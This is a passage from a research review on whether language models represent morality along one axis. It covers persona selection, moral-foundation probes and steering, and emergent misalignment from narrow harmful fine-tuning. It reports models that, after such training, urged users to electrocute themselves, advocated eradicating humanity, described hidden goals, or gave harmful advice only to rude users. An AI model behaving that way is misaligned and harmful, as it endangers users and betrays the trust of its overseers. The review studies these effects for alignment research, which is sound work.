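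All of this could be true without having anything to do with the model's conduct. A novelist can understand how a sadist thinks without being one, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these directions. There is some evidence that similar directions affect what models produce. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) shifted a word's representation along one scale of meaning and found that the model's associations for that word also changed on other scales, in proportion to their cosine similarity with the first. But this result still concerns how a model describes things, and the argument needs premise 4 to extend it to conduct.

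### The Persona Selection Model

The main defence of premise 4 is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

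The formal version of the persona selection model consists of four claims. First, pretraining gives the language model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Second, post-training updates this distribution by treating each example as evidence, so hypotheses that predict the example gain weight and others lose it. Third, the result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift it further. Fourth, the Assistant's traits strongly influence how the system behaves.

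Suppose developers fine-tune a model on false expense claims, and the model starts with three weighted hypotheses about the Assistant's character. To update the weights, we multiply each one by the probability that such a character would write a false claim, then rescale them to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis about the Assistant | Starting weight | Probability of a false claim | Product | Weight after one example |
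|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97% | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 6% |
| Bad in every respect | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 63% |
| Cheats on expenses but is otherwise decent | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 31% |

Further examples would reduce the probability of the honest hypothesis to almost zero. But the thoroughly bad character would stay twice as likely as the petty cheat, because both predict the examples equally well. How far the cheating spreads to other traits therefore depends on how common the two characters were in the pretraining text, and narrow training will produce a thoroughly bad character if most cheats in that text are thoroughly bad.

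This also answers an earlier objection to drawing conclusions from correlations between people. Gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller, but if we replace a man with a heavier one, the new man will probably be taller. If Marks and colleagues are right, fine-tuning is more like replacing the bookkeeper with a different person than like changing her habits.

Their evidence includes models that generalised in odd but understandable ways. A model trained to write insecure code produced text expressing a desire to harm humans, and one trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38. Both results make sense as guesses about who would have written the training examples. Inoculation prompting provides even better evidence. Researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompts to request it, and the resulting model does not become broadly misaligned. A decent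 assistant might well write insecure code on request, so the examples are no longer evidence of bad character. This result would be hard to explain if writing insecure code damaged a model's morality regardless of context.

### What the model of personas leaves out

Two studies from 2026 suggest that selecting a persona is only part of what fine-tuning does. In one of them, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues found that different ways of inducing the same trait had different side effects, and that correlations between human traits predicted these effects only modestly. They call the Persona Selection Model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

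A different problem arises in *Story Imprinting* (2026), where researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. It is unclear why the stories should have changed the Assistant, since they were about humans and contained no direct evidence about it.

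Marks and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to explain everything, and that they expect the Assistant to vary with context. Another result from *Story Imprinting* supports them. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the model adopted the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. So the model seems to treat the Assistant as similar to certain people.

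The same study found that stated moral views can also transfer. In one set of stories, characters from elite universities argued for protecting future generations, while those from other universities argued for helping people alive today. After training on these stories, the model favoured future generations in 55% of its free-form answers, compared with 27% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

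The experiment with rude users matters most for the question of a single axis, because the model acquired one vice and otherwise remained helpful. In terms of the expenses example, the stories may have made the decent character with one flaw more likely than the thoroughly bad one. If so, how far bad conduct spreads depends on both how bad the conduct is and what kind of person the training examples suggest.

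### An axis from assistant training

A rival explanation is based on how assistants are trained rather than on human psychology. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless at the same time, and often reward each answer with a single score. A model might therefore learn one internal feature for "answers that trainers approve of", and many good behaviours could depend on it. Narrow harmful training would weaken this feature and, with it, all of those behaviours. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) credits a similar idea to Giordani, who argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training by interfering with a shared mechanism.

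If assistant training were the only source of the axis, bad conduct should not spread in models that never had such training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a partial test with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Bad conduct can therefore spread without harmlessness training, though this model had still learned to be helpful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested base models, which have had only pretraining. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, showed partial emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

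Marks and colleagues also cite a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans, so assistant training cannot be its only source.

Assistant training could still strengthen the axis. Hunter and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift towards its base model whichever trait they trained, as if fine-tuning undid part of its assistant training. Post-training also changes what models have learned from human text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched human behaviour slightly less well than their base models did. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion as well as tuned ones do, but that alignment training rearranges the encoding. Similarly, pretraining may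 supply moral traits that assistant training then ties more closely together, but this is speculative.

One result fits both explanations. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), changing how the pretraining text discussed AI lowered misalignment in some of the finished models, but all of them still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning might damage a shared mechanism regardless of the pretraining text. Alternatively, giving the thoroughly bad character a low starting weight may offer little protection, since one false claim in the expenses example raised that weight from 2% to 63%.

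### What each view predicts

If premises 2 to 4 are roughly right, different views of human morality lead to different predictions about models. The predictions for steering depend on the cosine similarity between directions. For example, if the directions for cruelty and dishonesty have a cosine of 0.3, moving the activations 10 units towards cruelty also moves them 3 units towards dishonesty, though the cosine alone does not determine how much the model's behaviour changes.

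The assistant-training explanation predicts much the same as a single disposition for finished assistants, but a weaker axis or none in base models.

A single human disposition is harder to distinguish from bundled descriptions, because both predict that bad conduct will spread widely. One clue is whether a misbehaving model resembles a real wrongdoer or a fictional one. Most programmers who plant a vulnerability probably don't want to rule the world, but models trained on insecure code have produced text expressing that desire. When Marks and colleagues started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Both cases look more like fiction than ordinary human wrongdoing.

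| View | Internal geometry | Spread of narrow harmful training | Steering one trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single disposition | Directions for different moral traits nearly coincide | All moral traits get worse, whatever the examples are about | All other moral traits move the same way |
| Independent mechanisms | Directions are close to right angles | Only the trained trait gets worse | Other traits hardly move |
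| Several correlated traits | Cosines are moderate, and higher within groups such as care and fairness | Closely related traits get worse, and others change less | Closely related traits move most |
| Bundled descriptions | One good-versus-bad axis for characters, separate from competence | Wide if the examples suggest a villain, narrow if they suggest a decent person with one flaw | Traits that go together in stories move together, including villainous ones such as arrogance |

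## How language models represent different moral concerns

Two studies from 2026 compared the directions that represent different moral foundations inside language models. If a model has a single moral axis, these directions should nearly coincide. One study concludes that the foundations are separate, and the other that they are distinct but share a common part. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers subtracted to find each direction.

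### Telling moral text from other text

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Chenxiao Yu and colleagues, covers 14 open models: seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the seven assistants that developers trained from them.

Yu and colleagues started with published one-sentence stories, each about a violation of one foundation, and had another language model write more until they had over 200 per foundation. In one care story, a girl points and smirks when a stranger drops a phone on a train. A further set described breaches of social convention, as a non-moral comparison. The researchers ran every story through each model and recorded the activations at the last word. They then calculated:

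**care direction = average for care stories − average for convention stories**

They rescaled the result to a length of 1 and did the same for the other four foundations. To test the directions on new text, they used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. A post's score is how far its activations extend along a direction. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher than non-moral posts.

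The differences are small, though. For authority, the easiest foundation to detect, a random post about it outscored a random non-moral post about 61% of the time in the median base model, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the hardest, the figure was 56%. The researchers also took these results from the best layer for each foundation, choosing only among layers where the difference was in the expected direction. In the smaller Llama base model, the difference was reversed in a third of layers.

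The result also doesn't show that the five directions differ from one another. A single detector of moral content would score posts about care, loyalty and purity higher than non-moral posts, so it would also succeed 35 times out of 35.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Yu and colleagues present their results as support for moral pluralism over the view that morality has a single dimension, harm. To compare the foundations, they calculated further directions by subtracting one foundation's average from another's. But this removes whatever the two foundations have in common.

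Suppose a model represents every moral violation as 10 units along a common direction for wrongness, plus 1 unit along a direction for the particular foundation violated. All these directions are at right angles to each other, and non-moral text lies at zero. The table compares two ways of calculating a vector for each of the five foundations.

| What we subtract from the care average | What remains | Cosine between two foundations' vectors |
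|---|---|---|
| Non-moral text | 10 units of wrongness, 1 unit of care | 100/101 = 0.99 |
| The average of the other four foundations | 1 unit of care, minus a quarter unit of each of the others | −0.25 |

The same model appears to merge all moral concerns into one under the first method and to keep them well apart under the second. The second cosine would still be −0.25 if the common part were a hundred times larger, so this kind of separation cannot refute a common core. Dyadic morality also allows a model to distinguish one kind of victim from another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the distances between foundations do not directly test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human morality.

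Subtracting the same neutral text from every concept causes the opposite error, making unrelated concepts look similar. Suppose the averages for two concepts and a set of neutral sentences are three perpendicular vectors of length 1. Subtracting the neutral average from each concept's average gives two vectors of length √2. Their dot product is 1 because both contain the same neutral part, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Reblitz-Richardson produced this effect in a real model by contrasting six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, and the average cosine was 0.53. The directions that Yu and colleagues calculated from convention stories also share a comparison set, so a positive cosine between them would be hard to interpret.

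### A common part in six directions

Reblitz-Richardson tried to avoid both errors by pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The study is a small single-author preprint, run entirely on one laptop. It covers three base models from Ai2, the smallest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each of the original five foundations and one for liberty, each on 32 pairs of sentences.

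The study calls the possible outcomes collapse (cosines near 1), isolation (cosines near 0) and integration (distinct directions with a structured overlap).

In the smallest model, the average cosine was about 0.26 across the layers where the estimates were stable. At a typical layer, every pair was positive, from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. With six directions, the formula for the first component gives:

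**share = [1 + 5 × 0.26] / 6 = 38%**

If the six directions were unrelated, each component would account for about 17%. Instead, the first accounts for 38% and the other five for about 12% each. By Del Giudice's measure, the six directions behave like a little over five independent ones, so they are far from collapsing into one. Reblitz-Richardson also measured 38% for the first component, but this is not additional evidence for a common part, because the share follows from the average cosine.

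As a baseline, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes for non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) in the same way, pairing each sentence with a matched neutral one. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so the method alone does not explain the overlap among the moral directions.

A fairer baseline would use six topics from a single non-moral field, because care and loyalty are both part of morality, while tense and sentiment have no subject in common. Probes for six different sports, for example, might share a "sport" component as large as the moral one.

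Each probe also has 2,049 adjustable numbers but learns from only 64 sentences, which limits how precisely it can estimate a direction. In a space this large, the random errors in two estimated directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so they tend to push the cosine towards 0. The true overlap may therefore be larger than 0.26.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis in a larger model with 30 published stories, and the average cosine between directions ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. But the directions were all computed against the same neutral baseline, which can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that the directions' common part exists outside the original sentences.

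### Whether the foundations form groups

Reblitz-Richardson also looked for a division between the individualizing foundations (care and fairness, with liberty added) and the binding ones, but found no sign of it. The cosines published for one middle layer average 0.265 for pairs of foundations from the same group and 0.260 for pairs from different groups.

The formal test was too weak to settle the matter because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the predicted division had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 0.10, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth.

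Yu and colleagues, using different models and text, did not find the two groups either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. In the smaller Llama assistant, for example, the distance between loyalty and authority was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 between purity and authority. They describe care and purity as relatively isolated, with fairness, loyalty and authority between them.

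The two studies differ on purity. Purity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues examined, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found that care and purity clustered together in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers. The discrepancy could come from the different models, sentences or contrasts used, and it is a reason not to read much into any particular grouping.

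The missing division is only weak evidence against the foundations themselves, since Atari and colleagues found that people's moral concerns don't divide this way in most countries. Another result from Reblitz-Richardson is harder to reconcile with a strong version of pluralism. When a program grouped moral sentences by the similarity of their activations, without using foundation labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. The agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe trained with foundation labels can detect the foundations, but they are not the main way the model's activations differ across moral text.

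### Before and after assistant training

A model acquires these patterns early in training. Ai2 published 37 snapshots of its smallest model from the first part of pretraining, and Reblitz-Richardson calculated the six directions in each. The table shows some of the results.

| Training step | Average cosine | Average accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
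| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

At step 0 the model's weights were random, so the probes did no better than chance. The six directions then quickly became more similar, and after step 5,000 they slowly became less similar. Whatever they share was therefore present long before anyone trained the model as an assistant. This fits the results from Yu and colleagues, whose directions also worked in base models.

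Assistant training affected the directions differently across models. It made care easier to distinguish from non-moral text in the smaller Llama model, and did the same for purity in Mistral's model. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it made all five foundations harder to distinguish. The larger Llama model hardly changed. If assistant training tied all moral concerns together, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

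In three of the assistants, fairness, loyalty and authority formed a tight cluster, which is one hint that moral concerns are tied together. Care and purity did not join the cluster. Yu and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards compliance, which seems plausible, but they did not test this.

### Steering questionnaire answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model does or only reflect what a text is about. They steered each model along each direction, at positive and negative strengths of up to 20% of the typical size of the activations, and had the model answer the revised moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation changed almost linearly with steering strength. Adding the care direction raised endorsement of care, and subtracting it lowered it. Steering at these strengths did little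 harm to general knowledge, lowering test scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

This is good evidence that the directions can affect answers, but 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers searched every layer for one where the answers rose in a straight line, and reported the layer where they rose most steeply. The effects also varied widely. In the smaller Llama assistant, the effect for care was about six times as strong as the effect for authority.

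The main gap is that the researchers scored only the foundation they were steering. If the care direction had raised loyalty and purity as much as care, the 68 successes would look the same, so a model with one moral axis could produce them all.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They steered 14 models along a direction from authority to care, then gave them a questionnaire about general values. If the models distinguish care from authority, steering towards care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity. The answers moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases (76%), compared with the 50% expected by chance, although the cases are not independent because several of the scores overlap. Still, a model that had completely merged care with authority could not behave like this. The result is compatible with a large common part and small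 differences, because subtracting authority from care to get the steering direction removes what they share.

### Subject matter and valence

All of these directions have a more basic limitation as evidence about a good-versus-bad axis. The sentences "The bookkeeper padded her expenses" and "The bookkeeper returned an overpayment" are both about fairness, and neither is neutral. A probe that detects fairness should give both a high score, even though they differ in moral valence (whether something is morally good or bad).

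Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, so they detect whether a sentence is about morality. Yu and colleagues used only moral violations and compared them with breaches of convention. Their directions could capture some valence (how good or bad an act is), since the moral stories describe worse acts than the conventional ones, but they did not contrast cruelty with kindness or betrayal with loyalty.

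The steering results suggest that the directions represent the subject matter of a moral concern more than badness. The care direction comes from stories about people being cruel, yet adding it made models endorse care more strongly. If it mainly represented badness, we might expect adding it to make them endorse care less.

Yu and colleagues also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, programs that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In the smaller Llama assistant, the features closest to the care direction included one for descriptions of extreme suffering. Those closest to the authority direction included one for organisational procedures and another that responded to phrases such as "assistant professor". These features represent topics, and a model could represent all of them without representing any moral judgement about them.

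A direct test of a good-versus-bad axis would need good and bad examples of the same subject. For each foundation, researchers could subtract the average representation of bad acts from that of good ones, giving a direction from cruelty to kindness, for example, or from cheating to fairness. High cosines between these directions would suggest that the model represents goodness in much the same way across subjects, while low cosines would suggest that it represents kindness and fairness as good in different ways. Either result is possible whether the directions for subject matter overlap a little or a lot.

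Even high cosines would need another control, because moral text is also emotional. A child's kindness to a stranger is pleasant to read about, but so is a sunny afternoon, which has no moral content. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this problem and says the missing test is to build directions for pleasant and unpleasant events without moral content and compare them with the moral directions.

Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their stories with a program that scores the words in a text as positive or negative. The stories about the five foundations were not uniformly more negative than the convention stories, and the loyalty stories were more positive on average. But this check measures wording, and a sentence about a man who cheerfully abandons his team for a better offer contains several positive words even though it describes a betrayal.

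Models seem to track non-moral valence, so it should be possible to run the missing test, which is to compare a model's direction for good news with its direction for good deeds. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compared three models' responses to good and bad news, and the responses shifted as expected for 79% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of news. If the two directions were nearly the same, the supposed moral axis might only separate pleasant text from unpleasant text.

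### When moral value affects other judgements

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) come closer to isolating moral valence. They built their moral direction by subtracting the average for 48 very bad acts from the average for 48 very good ones. Then they tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or high price.

One study used 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set of 68 sentences kept the acts but mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. In both sets, the morality of the act was unrelated to the sentence's grammar or the object's price. People easily distinguished grammar from morality, and their average ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05.

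Cho and colleagues gave the same task to about thirty models, including open ones from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how strongly morality affected the other ratings for some of these models.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
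| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an ungrammatical one about paying for clean water in poor villages. Its price ratings also followed the morality of the act much more closely than the price of the object.

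Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 when Cho and colleagues used sentences that were equally predictable at each level of grammar. This suggests that the model isn't just responding to how unusual bad acts and bad grammar are.

The influence ran only one way, since grammatical errors and expensive watches had almost no effect on moral ratings. In the models for which the researchers give detailed figures, these ratings correlated with human ones at 0.91 or more. A similar asymmetry appeared in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, where a sentence's position along the grammar direction depended on both its grammar and the morality of the act, but its position along the moral direction did not depend on grammar.

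To test whether moral information caused the errors, Cho and colleagues used ablation, which removes a direction from the activations. If x is the activations and v is a direction of length 1, ordinary ablation replaces x with x − (x·v)v. This did not work reliably, so they subtracted twice as much, x − 2(x·v)v, which reverses the sign of the moral part. In Qwen2.5 7B, doing this at the best layer raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Intervening in the middle layers also improved grammar ratings. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

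The improvement from reversal is slightly puzzling. If morality affected grammar ratings in a fixed proportion, reversing it completely would make good deeds seem ungrammatical, and the ratings would be no more accurate than before. Reversal at one layer is probably only partly effective, because other layers still carry the original information. The same intervention lowered the match between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, which is far from a complete reversal. The experiment therefore shows that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but not that anyone can cleanly remove it.

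These results give limited support to an evaluative axis wider than morality. If a model had one axis for everything good, bad grammar should make an act seem worse, but it did not. The relation between morality and price changed sign inside the models. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and economic directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and at −0.80 in a middle one. The errors look more like a halo effect. They vary greatly between models and did not appear in the large closed models' ratings.

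Cho and colleagues built their single moral direction from a mix of many kinds of good and bad acts, so it also cannot show whether models represent kindness, honesty and loyalty alike. They found the same overlap in base models as in assistants, and suspect that it comes from the many uses of words such as "good" in pretraining text. They also suggest that the effects of narrow harmful training spread because models already represent different kinds of badness close together, but they have not yet tested this.

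## Whether narrow harmful training moves a model along one direction

If models represent different kinds of badness close together, as Cho and colleagues suspect, training a model on one kind should bring out the others. Emergent misalignment looks like such an effect, and several researchers have attributed it to a single direction that many kinds of harmful training share. But bad conduct could spread widely along several directions, and two models could share a direction for different reasons.

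### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. In one example, the program should accept web addresses only from the user's own company, but a missing backslash makes it also accept some of an attacker's addresses.

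The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues describe it telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating that humanity be eradicated. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey showing that experts had not expected this.

In the most informative control, users requested the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. As with inoculation prompting, the resulting models did not become broadly misaligned.

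Many later studies measure the effect with Betley and colleagues' method. The model answers eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used this method on four open models they had fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned the same models on good answers in the same fields, the rate stayed below 0.5%, so fine-tuning on these subjects does not by itself cause the effect.

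### Persona features

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Reasoning models also became misaligned when they were trained without example answers, using only a score that rewarded bad ones. Because a score conveys far less information than 6,000 written answers, the paper suggests that broad misalignment may draw on something the model already represents.

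To find out what that is, they used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features. They shortlisted the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, then added each to the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions by giving it a persona. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one, whether the training data was advice or code.

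The toxic persona feature is the best evidence for a single axis, but the researchers also found nine others, most of which represent sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The features' directions are more alike than random ones but clearly distinct, and their effects differ. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire did make it less accurate. The researchers also selected all ten features by their effect on one overall misalignment score, so the features would appear to belong together even if they had little else in common.

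Vetter and colleagues found a similar variety in open models. They tested about 30 promising features per model, and roughly a fifth of them caused misalignment. Randomly chosen features almost never did. One feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. In the smaller Gemma 2, the three strongest features led to different kinds of answer to the same prompt: delusions of grandeur, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

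### Computing and removing a misalignment direction

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs only pairs of good and bad answers, much like the one Yu and colleagues used for moral foundations. Haseeb and Tahir took a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 50 prompts, averaged the model's activations at one layer over each answer, and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. The average of these differences, rescaled to length 1, is the misalignment direction v. Researchers can steer the model with v, or remove v from the activations x with the formula from the previous section, x − (x·v)v.

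Suppose a layer had only three numbers, for harmfulness, bluntness and medical vocabulary, and every pair of answers looked like the one in this table.

| | Harmfulness | Bluntness | Medical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answer | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Aligned answer | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Difference (length 5) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Direction v | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Activations for a new answer, x | 5 | 5 | 2 |
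| The same activations after removing v | −0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |

For the new answer, x·v is 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 7, so removal subtracts 7v. Medical vocabulary drops out of the direction because both answers in a pair cover the same topic. Bluntness remains in the direction, so removing the direction makes the model less blunt as well as less harmful. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that their own direction may encode the style or content of the answers as well as how bad they are.

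Style can also make two directions look alike. Suppose the direction from bad medical answers is one part medical harm to three parts bluntness, and the direction from bad financial answers is one part financial harm to three parts bluntness. Their cosine similarity is (3 × 3)/(√10 × √10) = 0.9, even though the two kinds of harm have nothing in common.

Similarity between directions is a large part of the case for a single axis. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues calculated directions for models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, far beyond chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model with a direction from another, so the directions affect behaviour.

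But steering a stylistic feature can change behaviour too. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty in a version of Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice, the model's misalignment rate fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. Successful steering therefore does not prove that a direction represents badness itself.

### Why training might favour the broad solution

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn just to give bad medical advice, or it could become misaligned more generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is much easier to learn. Soligo's team compared the two outcomes on efficiency (how much a given change to the model achieves) and stability (how well the result survives small disturbances).

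A simplified example shows how efficiency could produce broad misalignment. Suppose that training can change a model in two ways:

- Each unit of the general change makes all the model's advice 1 point worse.
- Each unit of the narrow change makes only its medical advice worse, and only by half a point, because limiting the damage to medicine takes extra adjustment.

The training examples require medical advice to become 10 points worse. Each unit of the general change makes advice on every subject 1 point worse, while each unit of the narrow change makes only medical advice worse, by 0.5 points. If training adjusts each part of the model in proportion to how much it helps, the general change grows twice as fast as the narrow one. The model then reaches the target with 8 units of the general change and 4 of the narrow one (8 + 4 × 0.5 = 10), and its advice on every other subject becomes 8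 points worse. Nothing in the training data discourages this, because all the examples are medical. Making only medical advice worse would take 20 units of the narrow change and something to discourage the general one, such as examples of good advice on other subjects.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rose and fell while they trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice. No run behaved clearly better elsewhere while fitting the examples equally well. This is only weak support for the idea that broad solutions are hard to avoid, because the researchers changed one aspect of training and, as they acknowledge, the runs may all have ended at the same solution.

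What a model learned before fine-tuning probably affects how easily it learns the general solution. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested this in a small artificial setup with controlled pretraining data. After narrow training on a task that was hard to learn, the bad behaviour spread further in models whose pretraining data contained more of it. The effect elsewhere rose from about 20% to 37% of the effect on the trained task. This fits the Persona Selection Model, in which the mix of characters in the pretraining text determines how far cheating spreads. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a full language model.

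### Advice and code

Li and colleagues doubt that all misaligned models share a direction. They point out that three popular datasets, which Turner and colleagues made about medicine, finance and extreme sports, share a format in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. Li and colleagues therefore compared models trained on advice with models trained on code. They also rewrote some datasets in the other format without changing the content. For example, they turned a bad answer about who may donate blood into a short program that returns the same answer. The table shows average cosines across layers.

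| Base model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
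| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The most revealing comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows, where format mattered more than content. The "odd tastes" are harmless statements of taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on them can also cause emergent misalignment. A model trained on them had a direction closer to the medical model's than did a model trained on the same medical advice in the form of code.

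Some of the low cosines could come from imprecise measurement. Changing the format roughly halved misalignment on average, which may have left fewer bad answers for calculating a direction, and random error pulls cosines towards 0. But this would not explain the results when Li and colleagues removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3% when they removed its own direction, but rose to 15.3% when they removed the insecure-code model's direction instead.

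If both models had moved along one universal direction, removing it should have helped in both cases. The increase suggests that the insecure-code direction includes something that restrained the medical model's answers, though Li and colleagues do not identify it. They tested this on only one model and do not report the effect of removing a random direction, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

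The toxic persona feature, by contrast, became more active in GPT-4o after training on either advice or code. Both results could be right, because a direction calculated from whole answers combines everything that differs between good and bad ones. Two models might therefore share one feature and still have very different overall directions. The results also come from different models and methods, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same model.

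### Where misalignment spreads

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. They collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil rating across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

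A single answer is harder to predict than that correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the random variation, and reported the layer that worked best. Zhang and colleagues used the activations before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation, so the spread is still partly predictable. If the pattern holds for other kinds of training, a model trained to falsify expense claims would be most likely to misbehave when a request resembles an expense claim.

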